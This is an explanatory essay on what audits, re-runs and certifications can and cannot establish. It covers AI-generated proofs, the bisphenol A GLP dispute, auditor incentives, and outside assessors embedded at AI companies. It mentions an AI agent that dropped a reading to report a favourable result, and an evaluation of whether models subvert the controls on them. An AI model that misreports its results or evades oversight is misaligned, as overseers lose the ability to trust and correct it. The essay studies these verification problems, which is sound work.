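OpenAI announced ten results on August 1, 2026. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. The company Noze notes in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* that the Lean files list twelve main statements and the axioms behind each. Someone checking the translation into Lean can therefore read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The files gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not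 begun.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) brings together 18 assessments of individual chapters. No confirmed substantive error in a main result remained.

Chapter 8, on a limit to the volume of certain convex shapes, received two assessments. One recommended minor revision, and the other recommended major revision because several steps were too compressed to check independently. Neither found an error. The Lean files record no gaps in the main result of any chapter, so the Chapter 8 theorem has a formal proof even though a specialist could not fully verify the written one.

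An objection to Chapter 6 was the auditors' mistake. The chapter uses a bar over a symbol to mean that an event does not happen, and one condition concerned the probability of failure. Software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to concern the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. AI auditors often work from extracted text, so they should check the original page before reporting a wrong sign or symbol.

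Some of the 18 assessments went through individual lemmas, and others looked mainly at the structure of a proof. Three chapters had only one assessment each. Sienicki and Sienicki disclose that they also organised the project and contributed to its reviews. The assessments are therefore not 18 complete, independent verifications.

Later research provides a more independent check on some chapters. Chapter 7 shows that a problem about finding the nearest point in a grid is hard to solve even approximately, within a factor of *n*^(1/400). A later paper by Song raised that factor to almost *n*^(1/8). If Song's proof is valid and the two papers use the same definitions and assumptions, Chapter 7's weaker result follows even if OpenAI's argument is flawed.

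Chapter 4 disproves a conjecture by constructing infinitely many counterexamples. Zhou separately found a pair of counterexamples, which also disproves the conjecture but does not confirm the infinite family.

### Re-running an analysis

Most findings outside mathematics have no formal proof, but someone can often re-run the analysis. In CODECHECK, a scheme that Daniel Nüst and Stephen Eglen described in 2021, the author provides the code, the data and a list of the files that the code should produce. Another researcher, the codechecker, runs the code, compares the output with the paper, and publishes a certificate describing what they ran and what matched. Codecheckers record problems but do not have to fix them, and they do not judge whether the method was sound.

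Eglen issued one of these certificates in June 2020 for Imperial College London's model of the Covid-19 epidemic. A report based on the model had estimated in March that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Eglen ran a tidied version of the code that the team had since released, and most of the numbers came out within 5% of the published ones. The certificate was useful because critics had questioned whether anyone could reproduce the results. It did not cover the report's assumptions about how easily the virus spread and how many infected people it killed, so a perfect re-run would have repeated any errors in them.

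A re-run can reveal a reported number that the code does not produce, as happened with some of the AI-written papers that Meng and colleagues audited, but not a mistake in the code itself. In the COPD trial that *JAMA* retracted, a line of the code swapped the two groups, so every re-run would have given the same reversed result.

Rewriting the analysis in different software helps a little more. Eigner and colleagues describe a tool that carries out the same plan separately in Python and R and compares the numbers. Agreement makes a bug in either program unlikely, but it doesn't reveal errors in the plan, because both programs follow it.

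### New data

In the earlier Cashmeran example, an AI agent dropped one of eight readings and reported that the chemical lowered receptor activity by 4%. Four checks would test different parts of that result:

| Check | What changes | Result | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run the code | Nothing | 4% | A misreported number or a missing file |
| Same plan in other software | The program | 4% | A bug in one of the programs |
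| New analysis of the same readings | The choices | 13% if the dropped reading goes back in | A result that depends on one choice |
| Independent replication | The cells, plates and readings | Unknown until someone does it | A chance result or a faulty plate |

An AI agent could do the first three in minutes, but none of them adds evidence about Cashmeran. With only seven readings, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 1% to 7%. Re-running the code a hundred times would not narrow it, but taking four times as many readings would cut its width by about half or a little more.

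Re-running the *Lancet* hydroxychloroquine analysis on Surgisphere's data could have reproduced the published death rates even if the patients did not exist. The RECOVERY trial tested the drug itself because it enrolled new patients.

New data do not help if the method is unsuitable. Repeating the TGN1412 safety study on different macaques would probably have given the same false reassurance.

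## How much a clean audit says about truth

For almost twenty years, scientists have argued about whether some well-documented animal studies of bisphenol A (BPA) used a method that could have detected harm at low doses. Manufacturers use BPA to make polycarbonate plastic and the epoxy resins that line food cans, and small amounts get into food. BPA weakly mimics the hormone oestrogen. In 2008 the FDA, in a draft assessment, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) considered BPA safe at the levels people consumed. They relied mainly on a few industry-funded GLP studies. Hundreds of academic studies had reported harm in animals at very low doses, but few academic researchers had followed GLP, and the regulators gave their work much less weight.

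### The case against preferring GLP studies

In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (2008), Myers, vom Saal and colleagues objected that GLP does not cover the quality of a study's design, the skill of its technicians or the sensitivity of its measurements. Several of them had produced the academic studies in question. They mainly criticized a mouse study that Rochelle Tyl directed at RTI International, a research institute, with funding from a chemical industry association.

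Myers and colleagues' most important criticism concerned the positive control, a group of animals given a substance known to have an effect. If these animals show no effect, the experiment could not have detected one. Tyl's positive control mice did respond, but they received at least 80 micrograms (µg) of oestradiol, a natural oestrogen. (All doses here are per kilogram of body weight per day.) BPA usually needs about 1,000 times the dose of oestradiol to act through the classical oestrogen receptor. Myers and colleagues concluded that Tyl's mice would not react to less than about 10,000 to 100,000 µg of BPA, whereas the academic studies had reported effects at 2 to 20 µg.

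They also pointed out that the prostates of Tyl's untreated mice weighed over 70 milligrams, compared with about 40 in other laboratories, which suggested that technicians had weighed other tissue along with the prostates. The feed might have masked the effects of oestrogens. The study relied on methods from the 1950s, such as weighing organs, and did not test the brain or behaviour, which the largest share of low-dose research examined.

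Tyl (2009) replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* that her mice had responded to a tenth of the oestradiol dose in the positive control. She had chosen the higher dose because it produced the fullest range of effects. This answers part of the criticism. But if BPA is 1,000 times weaker, mice that react to about 8 µg of oestradiol would react to about 8,000 µg of BPA, which is still at least 400 times the doses in dispute. Either the mice were too insensitive, or BPA at those doses is too weak to act through that receptor.

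Tyl, in turn, criticized the academic studies. Many researchers had given BPA by injection or implanted pump, but people swallow it, and the gut and liver turn more than 95% of a swallowed dose into an inactive form. The laboratory of Frederick vom Saal, one of her critics, had reported enlarged prostates in groups of only six or seven male mice, and two larger studies had failed to replicate the result.

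In those two studies, the positive control, a low dose of the oestrogenic drug DES, had no effect either, so Myers and colleagues considered the experiments failures, as did an expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program. Tyl answered that vom Saal had recommended that dose himself, and that nobody had replicated its supposed effect on the prostate. The argument was hard to settle because judging whether the experiments worked required knowing whether low doses of DES enlarge the prostate, which is nearly the same question as the one about BPA. The sociologist Harry Collins called this kind of circle the experimenters' regress.

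### The prostate weights and an 11-day audit

Tyl maintained that her prostate weights were well within the range that other laboratories had published. The untreated young males in her BPA study averaged 72 to 74 milligrams. The weights in her table of other laboratories' results ran from 16 to 59 milligrams, except for one of 105 milligrams from mice 77 weeks old. vom Saal and Myers (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, added that one of her sources had compared two laboratories, and that she had listed the one with an average of 58 milligrams but not the one with an average of 35.

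They also accused her of giving inconsistent ages for the mice. According to the original article, some of the males were about 14 weeks old when technicians dissected them. Tyl told an FDA hearing that they were 24 weeks old, and gave their age as 18 weeks in her 2009 reply. Prostates grow with age, so their age affected the comparison with other laboratories.

In *Good Laboratory Practices*, Tyl (2010) explained that the first figures were approximate and that she had since published the ages in detail. She reported that stored tissue blocks and slides showed no extra tissue and only normal rates of inflammation. FDA auditors had spent 11 days at RTI in spring 2009 inspecting the records of her rat and mouse studies, "with no study findings".

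By her account, the study had a clean audit. An audit is a good way to check the mice's ages, because the raw data should contain the dates of birth and dissection. If the auditors found nothing wrong, the records were probably right and the errors were in the article and the testimony. But her critics had not seen the records and were not persuaded. The audit also could not show whether the mice were sensitive enough.

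A committee of the German Society of Toxicology later sided with Tyl in *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards*. It cited a newer experiment that was better evidence on the point than anything in Tyl's files. In that experiment, her strain of mouse and two strains of rat were about equally sensitive to a synthetic oestrogen.

### What GLP's defenders conceded

Five trade associations defended GLP in a letter, *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (Becker, Janus and colleagues, 2009). They argued that GLP studies deserve more weight because regulators can examine all of the studies' records, while a journal's reviewers usually see only a summary. They agreed that GLP should not be the only criterion. In *Good Laboratory Practices* (2010), Becker, Janus and colleagues denied wanting to exclude academic studies. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (*Good Laboratory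 Practices*, 2009) did not dispute GLP's original purpose of making fraud less likely.

Access to records can change a conclusion. McCarty, Borgert and Mihaich (2012), in *Information Quality in Regulatory Decision Making*, describe a rat study of the weedkiller atrazine in which males on a high dose developed mammary tumours. A scientific panel reanalysed the raw data and found that these rats had lived significantly longer than the untreated ones, which the journal's reviewers had missed. The panel attributed the tumours to old age.

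McCarty and colleagues do not claim that GLP guarantees correct conclusions. They also distinguish GLP from test guidelines, and much of the criticism of Tyl's study was about the guideline. A laboratory can apply GLP to a new and more sensitive method, though few academic laboratories want to pay to do so.

In *Does GLP enhance the quality of toxicological evidence for regulatory decisions?* (2016), Borgert, Becker and colleagues divide the assessment of a study into three phases: whether the work was sound and the measurements authentic, whether the design and results were good, and what the results imply. They write that GLP mainly addresses the first phase and part of the second, test guidelines address the second, and journal peer review mostly addresses the third. They defend GLP, and several of them work for chemical companies or their trade association, so their concession that it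 does not settle what the results imply is especially credible.

Becker and colleagues go too far when they write that laboratories around the world have extensively validated most required test methods. Lanzoni, Castoldi and colleagues (2019), in *Advancing human health risk assessment*, say that many animal tests have never been formally validated, and that their predictions for complex outcomes such as cancer are sometimes only 60% to 70% accurate.

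Borgert and colleagues also claim that GLP ensures a laboratory will detect contamination of its control animals. Myers and colleagues had reported that a polycarbonate fire released BPA into the RTI laboratory about three years before Tyl's study. If all the mice had absorbed some BPA, the treated and untreated groups would have looked more alike. A GLP laboratory would detect this only if it measured BPA in the right places. According to *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update*, monitoring the animals' housing for BPA set a later study apart from earlier guideline studies.

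### Which disputes an audit could settle

| Disagreement | What it concerned | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The age of the mice | Record | Dates of birth and dissection |
| Extra tissue on the prostates | Technicians' work | Stored slides and tissue blocks |
| BPA from the fire | Conditions in the laboratory | Measurements of BPA in cages, feed and untreated animals |
| Insensitive mice or feed | Choice of test | Experiments with low doses of known oestrogens |
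| No tests of behaviour | Choice of test | A study that includes them |
| Injecting BPA or feeding it | Choice of test | Levels of active BPA in animals' and people's blood |
| Whether a small change in tissue is harmful | Interpretation | Following animals until they become ill or stay healthy |

An audit can settle the first two, and the third if someone took the measurements. The other four mattered more to the decision about BPA, and checking Tyl's files would not have resolved them.

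Even people who trust the same record can draw different conclusions from it. *Qualichem In Vivo* describes how two European bodies interpreted Tyl's earlier rat study, which both considered to be of good quality. One set the highest dose without harm at 5,000 µg because the rats on 50,000 µg had lower body and organ weights. A year later, the other called those differences inconsistent and set the dose at 50,000 µg.

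### CLARITY-BPA

Three US federal bodies, the FDA, the National Toxicology Program and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, then set up a programme called CLARITY-BPA to try to get both camps to study the same animals. An FDA laboratory ran a two-year GLP study of rats, known as the core study, and 14 university teams used animals and tissue from it to measure the outcomes they considered important. According to *Consortium-Based Science*, the academics helped plan the study, and the National Toxicology Program held the codes so that nobody taking measurements knew which dose an animal had received.

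*Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* (Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer, 2025) summarises the design. Pregnant rats received BPA by stomach tube from the sixth day of pregnancy, and their pups received it from the day after birth, some until weaning and others for life. The study used five doses, from 2.5 to 25,000 µg, along with an untreated group and two positive control groups that received 0.05 or 0.5 µg of a synthetic oestrogen.

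The positive control worked, since the synthetic oestrogen clearly affected the females at 0.5 µg. Myers and colleagues had criticised Tyl's earlier study for using rats that needed at least 50 µg of the same substance, though those rats came from a different colony.

The core study's report, published in 2018, found no clear harm from BPA below 25,000 µg. Some statistically significant differences appeared at lower doses, but often at one dose and not at the next one up, or only in rats whose dosing stopped at weaning. At the top dose, the researchers thought BPA might have caused changes in the female reproductive tract and the male pituitary gland.

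The university teams' results led to a different interpretation. The 2023 perspective article *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* lists effects of the lowest dose in the brain, prostate, urinary tract, ovary, mammary gland and heart. The 2021 paper *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* stresses that the core study found no consistent low-dose effects even though the positive control worked.

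CLARITY-BPA largely removed the earlier arguments about contamination, ages and the positive control. The remaining disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Toxicologists usually expect a real effect to grow with the dose, so they attribute a difference that appears only at one low dose to chance. Many hormone researchers think hormones can act at a low dose and not at a higher one. If they are right, the usual rule discards real effects, but without the rule, researchers will mistake many chance differences for real effects in a study with hundreds of comparisons.

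Badding and colleagues show how much room for judgement remains. One of them worked for Covestro, a plastics manufacturer, and the others for Exponent, a consultancy. After a year, the rats that had received the top dose until weaning had ovaries averaging 136 milligrams, compared with 157 in untreated rats. They attribute the difference to unusually heavy ovaries in the untreated group, citing the average of 140 milligrams among untreated rats in the lifelong part of the study.

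They may be right, but they chose that comparison after they knew the results. They also report that the synthetic oestrogen reduced ovary weight, as did a much higher dose of BPA in an earlier study. They conclude that none of the changes was harmful and that 25,000 µg was a safe dose for the rats. An advantage of GLP is that someone who disagrees can use the same records, but the records don't show who is right.

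### Safe limits that differ by a factor of 250,000

Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024), in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, compare the daily intakes that European authorities have considered tolerable:

| Year | Authority | Tolerable daily intake, µg per kg | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | EFSA | 50 | Lower body and organ weights in Tyl's rats and mice |
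| 2015 | EFSA, provisionally | 4 | Kidney damage in Tyl's mice, with a larger safety margin |
| 2023 | BfR, Germany | 0.2 | Lower sperm counts in rats |
| 2023 | EFSA | 0.0002 | More of one type of immune cell in mice |

EFSA's newest limit for BPA comes from an academic study in which pregnant mice drank water containing the chemical. In the spleens of their female offspring, the share of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, rose from about 1.2% to 2.1% at the middle dose and 3.2% at the highest. EFSA converted the mouse dose to a human equivalent and applied a safety factor of 50. Older exposure estimates put the intake of adults in Europe at 500 to 2,000 times the resulting limit.

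Leist and colleagues, a German Research Foundation commission that advises on food safety, argue that EFSA should not have used this study. Nobody has replicated it or shown that the extra cells harm the mice, the raw data are unavailable, and the article does not identify the feed, which may have contained plant oestrogens. They add that CLARITY-BPA found no inflammation at much higher doses. The European Medicines Agency argued that CLARITY-BPA had also found no effect on Th17 cells, but the 2023 perspective article points out that nobody in the programme had measured them.

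EFSA had moved from relying on well-documented studies whose tests may have been insensitive to relying on a sensitive test with poor records. Insisting on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) can lead an official to trust tests that miss real effects, but ignoring record-keeping can lead to trusting poorly documented results.

The disagreement affects regulation. The EU banned BPA in most materials that touch food from January 2025, with transition periods. Badding and colleagues report that authorities in North America, Australia and Asia still see no significant risk from current diets. A bill in the US Congress would also ban BPA from food packaging (Rachal, 2026, *Bill in Congress targets ‘forever chemicals’ in food packaging*).

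### The chance that a positive finding is true

Tyl had quoted against the academic studies the claim that "most published research findings are false". It comes from *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who gave a formula for the chance that a positive finding is true. The formula also helps to show how much an audit can achieve. Slightly rearranged, it is:

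*PPV* = *R*(1 − *β* + *uβ*) / [*R*(1 − *β* + *uβ*) + *α* + *u*(1 − *α*)]

- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive findings that are true.
- *R* is the prior odds, the number of true hypotheses for each false one among those that researchers in a field test.
- *β* is the chance of missing a real effect, so 1 − *β* is the study's power.
- *α* is the significance threshold, the chance that an honest test of a false hypothesis comes out positive.
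- *u* is bias, the share of results that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive, for example because they tried several analyses and kept the best.

Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so the prior odds are 1 to 10. With power of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.05, they correctly find 80 effects and get 50 false positives. Without bias, 80 of the 130 positive findings are true, or 62%. A bias of 0.3 turns 6 of the 20 missed effects and 285 of the 950 correct negatives into positive findings. Then 86 of the 421 positive findings are true, or 20%.

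A perfect audit that removed all the bias would therefore triple the chance that a positive finding is true, from 20% to 62%. It would do much less for an unlikely hypothesis:

| Prior odds | Bias of 0.3 | No bias | No bias, and an unbiased replication succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 72% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 10 | 20% | 62% | 96% |
| 1 to 100 | 2.5% | 14% | 72% |

The last column assumes that another team repeats the study independently with the same power and threshold. At prior odds of 1 to 100, which may be realistic for an AI research system that screens thousands of ideas, even a positive finding with no bias has only a 14% chance of being true. One successful replication raises that chance to 72%.

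An audit mainly affects *u*. Auditors can find unreported analyses, dropped readings and abandoned experiments if the records include them. They can also confirm that the researchers used the planned threshold and sample size, so that *α* and the planned power describe the study as it was run. But the planned power assumes that the test responds to the effect, and if the mice are insensitive, an audit can't fix that. An audit also can't change *R*, which depends on how plausible the hypothesis was before the study began.

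The numbers in the table depend on assumptions, because nobody can directly count the true hypotheses in a field and Ioannidis chose his bias values as illustrations. Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland objected in 2007 that the formula treats every significant result alike, although a very small p-value is stronger evidence than one just under 0.05. In 2014 Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek estimated from published p-values that only about 14% of the findings in leading medical journals were false, though other statisticians disputed their method. None of this affects the narrower point that removing bias doesn't make an unlikely hypothesis likely.

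### A finding of no harm

Tyl's studies reported no harm at low doses, and so did the Cashmeran report, so their readers need the chance that a negative finding is true. The same reasoning gives that chance when there is no bias:

(1 − *α*) / (1 − *α* + *βR*)

Here *R* is the odds that the chemical is harmful at the tested dose. Suppose these odds are even. If the study has power of 0.8, a negative result makes it 83% likely that the dose is harmless. If the animals are so insensitive that the power is only 0.1, that probability is 51%, barely above the 50% before the study.

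Now suppose the laboratory hides 30% of its positive results, as IBT might have done. For the sensitive study, the 83% falls to 69%, so an audit that prevents the hiding is well worth doing. For the insensitive study, the figure is about 51% with or without the hiding. If Myers and colleagues were right about the mice, the 11-day inspection gave the FDA almost no information about whether low doses of BPA are safe, but if Tyl was right, it was useful.

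### When the auditor makes mistakes

Luo and colleagues' AI auditor was right 74% of the time when it had the logs and code, and 51% of the time when it had only the paper. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 studies with positive findings, 400 of which are flawed, and has one of these accuracy rates for both flawed and sound studies.

| | Auditor right 74% of the time | Auditor right 51% of the time |
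|---|---|---|
| Flawed studies that pass | 104 | 196 |
| Sound studies that pass | 444 | 306 |
| Share of passed studies that are flawed | 19% | 39% |

The better auditor cuts the share of flawed studies roughly in half, from 40% to 19%. The weaker one leaves it almost unchanged.

The 40% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If 10% of all the studies were flawed, about 4% of those that passed the better auditor would be flawed, and that share would rise to 58% if 80% of all the studies were flawed. A clean audit of work from a field or AI system with a poor record therefore deserves less trust, even if the auditor is the same. Assuming the auditor is equally accurate on flawed and sound studies is also a simplification. Luo and colleagues' auditor caught 78% of the flaws and passed 70% of the sound projects, which would lower the 19% to 17%.

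Knowing whether a study is sound doesn't settle whether its finding is true. Suppose that 20% of findings from flawed studies are true and 62% of those from sound studies are, as in Ioannidis's formula at prior odds of 1 to 10. Before the audit, a finding has a 45% chance of being true. Passing the better auditor raises this to 54%, while passing the weaker one leaves it at 45%. Even an auditor who never made a mistake could raise it only to 62%.

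### Whether better-run trials give different answers

These calculations depend on an assumption about how much bias a flaw causes. Researchers have tried to measure this bias by comparing clinical trials that used certain safeguards with trials of the same treatment that did not.

In 2018, Savović and colleagues compared the results of 2,443 randomised trials from 228 Cochrane analyses with the risk-of-bias ratings Cochrane's reviewers had given them. Trials with a high or unclear risk exaggerated the benefits of treatment on average. The odds ratio (the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment, divided by the odds without it) was 9% lower when the random sequence was doubtful, 8% lower when staff might have been able to foresee the next patient's group, and 13% lower when people might have known who received which treatment. If the odds ratio was 0.80 in well-blinded trials, it would be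 about 0.70 in poorly blinded ones.

The MetaBLIND study (Moustgaard and colleagues, 2020) covered 1,153 trials from 142 analyses and found no average difference between blinded and unblinded trials. For patient-reported results, the odds ratio was 9% lower when patients were not blinded, but the uncertainty ranged from 39% lower to 34% higher. The study therefore does not contradict Savović and colleagues, and it still recommended blinding as a precaution.

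Trial quality seems to predict results, but not strongly. A shift from 0.80 to 0.70 could make a useless drug look slightly helpful, but would rarely make a harmful one look like a cure. These averages may understate the effect of serious misconduct because the ratings came mostly from published reports, not audits of the records, and a report can describe perfect blinding even if the patients were fabricated.

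Safeguards against bias also differ from the other rules an audit checks. Preventing people from foreseeing the next allocation has a measured effect on results, but nobody has measured a comparable effect for a missing signature or a late form.

### Accreditation in forensic science

Courts have faced this problem with fingerprint, bullet and bite-mark comparisons. A judge cannot check whether two fingerprints match, so lawyers often point to the examiner's training, the laboratory's accreditation and its written procedures. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a September 2016 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, reviewed several of these comparison methods.

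The council distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable and accurate, with a known rate of error. Validity as applied means that the examiner was able to use the method properly and did so in the case at hand. A laboratory audit mainly provides evidence of validity as applied. The council denied that accreditation, standard protocols or professional experience "can substitute for actual evidence of foundational validity and reliability".

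The council wanted methods that depend on an examiner's judgement to be tested in black-box studies, in which many examiners compare samples whose true source the researchers know. Fingerprint comparison passed, but with more errors than many jurors would expect. The council calculated that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another. It found only one suitable study for firearms, which was not enough. Bite-mark analysis failed badly because examiners could not reliably agree on whether an injury was a human bite.

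In a January 2021 statement, the US Department of Justice rejected parts of the report, arguing that black-box studies are not the only way to validate a method and that one error rate cannot describe every examiner and laboratory. The second objection is reasonable, since a skilled examiner with two clear prints will make fewer mistakes than average. But it is a reason to run more detailed tests that measure separate error rates for clear and smudged prints, and an accreditation certificate contains no error rate.

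## Who audits, who pays and who is liable

Luo and colleagues' AI auditor had nothing to gain by passing a faulty study. Human auditors sometimes have something to gain, because the company they audit often chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment testing how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.

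Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. More than half of the clean reports were false. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of who paid the auditors from the effect of the auditors knowing that someone might measure again.

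### What a sponsor can do to a GLP study

Safety testing has the same weakness, because the sponsor of a GLP study pays the laboratory and usually hopes to sell the chemical. OECD's *Position Paper Regarding Possible Influence of Sponsors on Conclusions of GLP Studies* (2020) describes the points at which a sponsor could affect the outcome and what the laboratory should do about each.

In the most common case, a sponsor reads the draft report before the study director signs it. The sponsor may know the chemical well and catch a real mistake, but it may also press the director to call a liver effect "slight" instead of "adverse". OECD recommends that the laboratory keep the drafts or correspondence, and strongly recommends that quality assurance audit the report after the director addresses the sponsor's comments. An auditor can then compare the versions and see which conclusions changed and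 at whose request.

A sponsor can also hold up an unwelcome report by never returning its comments. OECD advises setting a deadline in the study plan or the contract, after which the study director issues the report with or without the comments. If the sponsor wants to reopen a finished report to reanalyse the data, the monitoring authorities will usually refuse unless a regulator asked for the new analysis. If a sponsor asks to turn a GLP study into a non-GLP one, the laboratory has to record the change in its master schedule.

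The sponsor and the laboratory sometimes belong to the same organisation. OECD permits this but strongly recommends that the study director and the sponsor's representative be different people. A sponsor may even supply the quality assurance staff for its own study. OECD warns that this may create a conflict of interest, and says the study plan should fully justify the arrangement if it is unavoidable.

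These measures work only on influence that someone writes down. A contract laboratory that wants the sponsor's next study may soften a conclusion without being asked, leaving no request in its files. Sponsors also have a legitimate reason to contact the laboratory, since OECD told them in *The Role and Responsibilities of the Sponsor* (1998) to take an active role in confirming that their studies complied with GLP. OECD conceded in 2020 that the GLP Principles and guidance did not sufficiently cover sponsors' influence.

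### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a high-risk medical device needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess such devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, chose the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's quality system from 1997.

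PIP's documents named a medical-grade silicone gel from the American company NuSil, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it mixed from industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide this from TÜV's auditors. The staff had time to hide it because TÜV announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008. TÜV never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French health inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010, after reports that the implants ruptured unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received them. In December 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

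PIP's record of what went into the implants was false, so an audit that relied on it could not expose the fraud. The women's lawyers argued that the purchase records could have exposed it, because PIP had bought far too little NuSil gel for the number of implants it made. An auditor could check this by dividing the amount of gel bought by the number of implants. Similarly, an auditor could check an AI agent's log against the model vendor's bill.

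Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body. In February 2017 the Court ruled in *Schmitt* that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but that if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but said that the conditions under which patients could claim damages from them were a matter for national law.

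A duty that begins only when there is evidence of a problem has an awkward side effect. An auditor that looks at less will find less evidence, and so will have fewer duties. Much therefore depends on whether a court asks only what the auditor knew, or also what a careful auditor would have noticed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, judges disagreed for years:

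| Date | French court | Outcome for TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence court of appeal | Not liable, because it had met its obligations |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court, in another case | Liable, with €60 million in provisional payments to about 20,000 women |
| October 2018 | Court of Cassation, the highest civil court | Set aside the 2015 judgment and sent the case to Paris |
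| May 2021 | Paris court of appeal | Negligent and liable |

Litigation continued after the Paris judgment over which women could claim and how much TÜV owed them. TÜV has always maintained that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it. Both can be true, but the French courts still had to decide whether TÜV should have detected the deception.

European lawmakers also changed the rules, and since May 2021 the medical device regulation has required notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. The testing adds a product check to what had been mainly an audit of paperwork.

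### Outside assessors at AI companies

AI companies have recently started to let outside assessors work on their premises. These assessors examine a company's claims about its own models and safeguards, not scientific findings in general, so an official could not use their reports to tell whether an AI agent was right about Cashmeran. But their agreements with the companies specify who controls access and publication, and differences in these terms affect what a reader can conclude.

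METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

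Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

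Readers therefore have METR's word for much of the case instead of Anthropic's. METR's word has some value because METR had seen material that let it contradict the company. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just under two and called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Someone with only the public report could not have known that the number was so close to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

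METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work, though it received free tokens (units of model use), which it mostly used to analyse data. It has also criticised the company. In May, METR (2026) wrote of an earlier Anthropic risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. Still, Anthropic decides whether METR gets access again, and an evaluator that depends on access may feel pressure even if it takes no money.

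Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is big enough not to depend on that money, but it has a commercial relationship to protect. Anthropic said in the same announcement that neither pooled nor government funding existed yet but that either would be better, a view the Gujarat experiment supports.

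OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Two of the assessors have published fuller terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs but does not otherwise pay it, and had to approve the staff it sent. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement on the other assessors' tasks.

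| Assessor | Subject | What it can publish | Notable restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up research | Its conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence | Anthropic can redact any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls | Two reports, including the questions it could not assess | It can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
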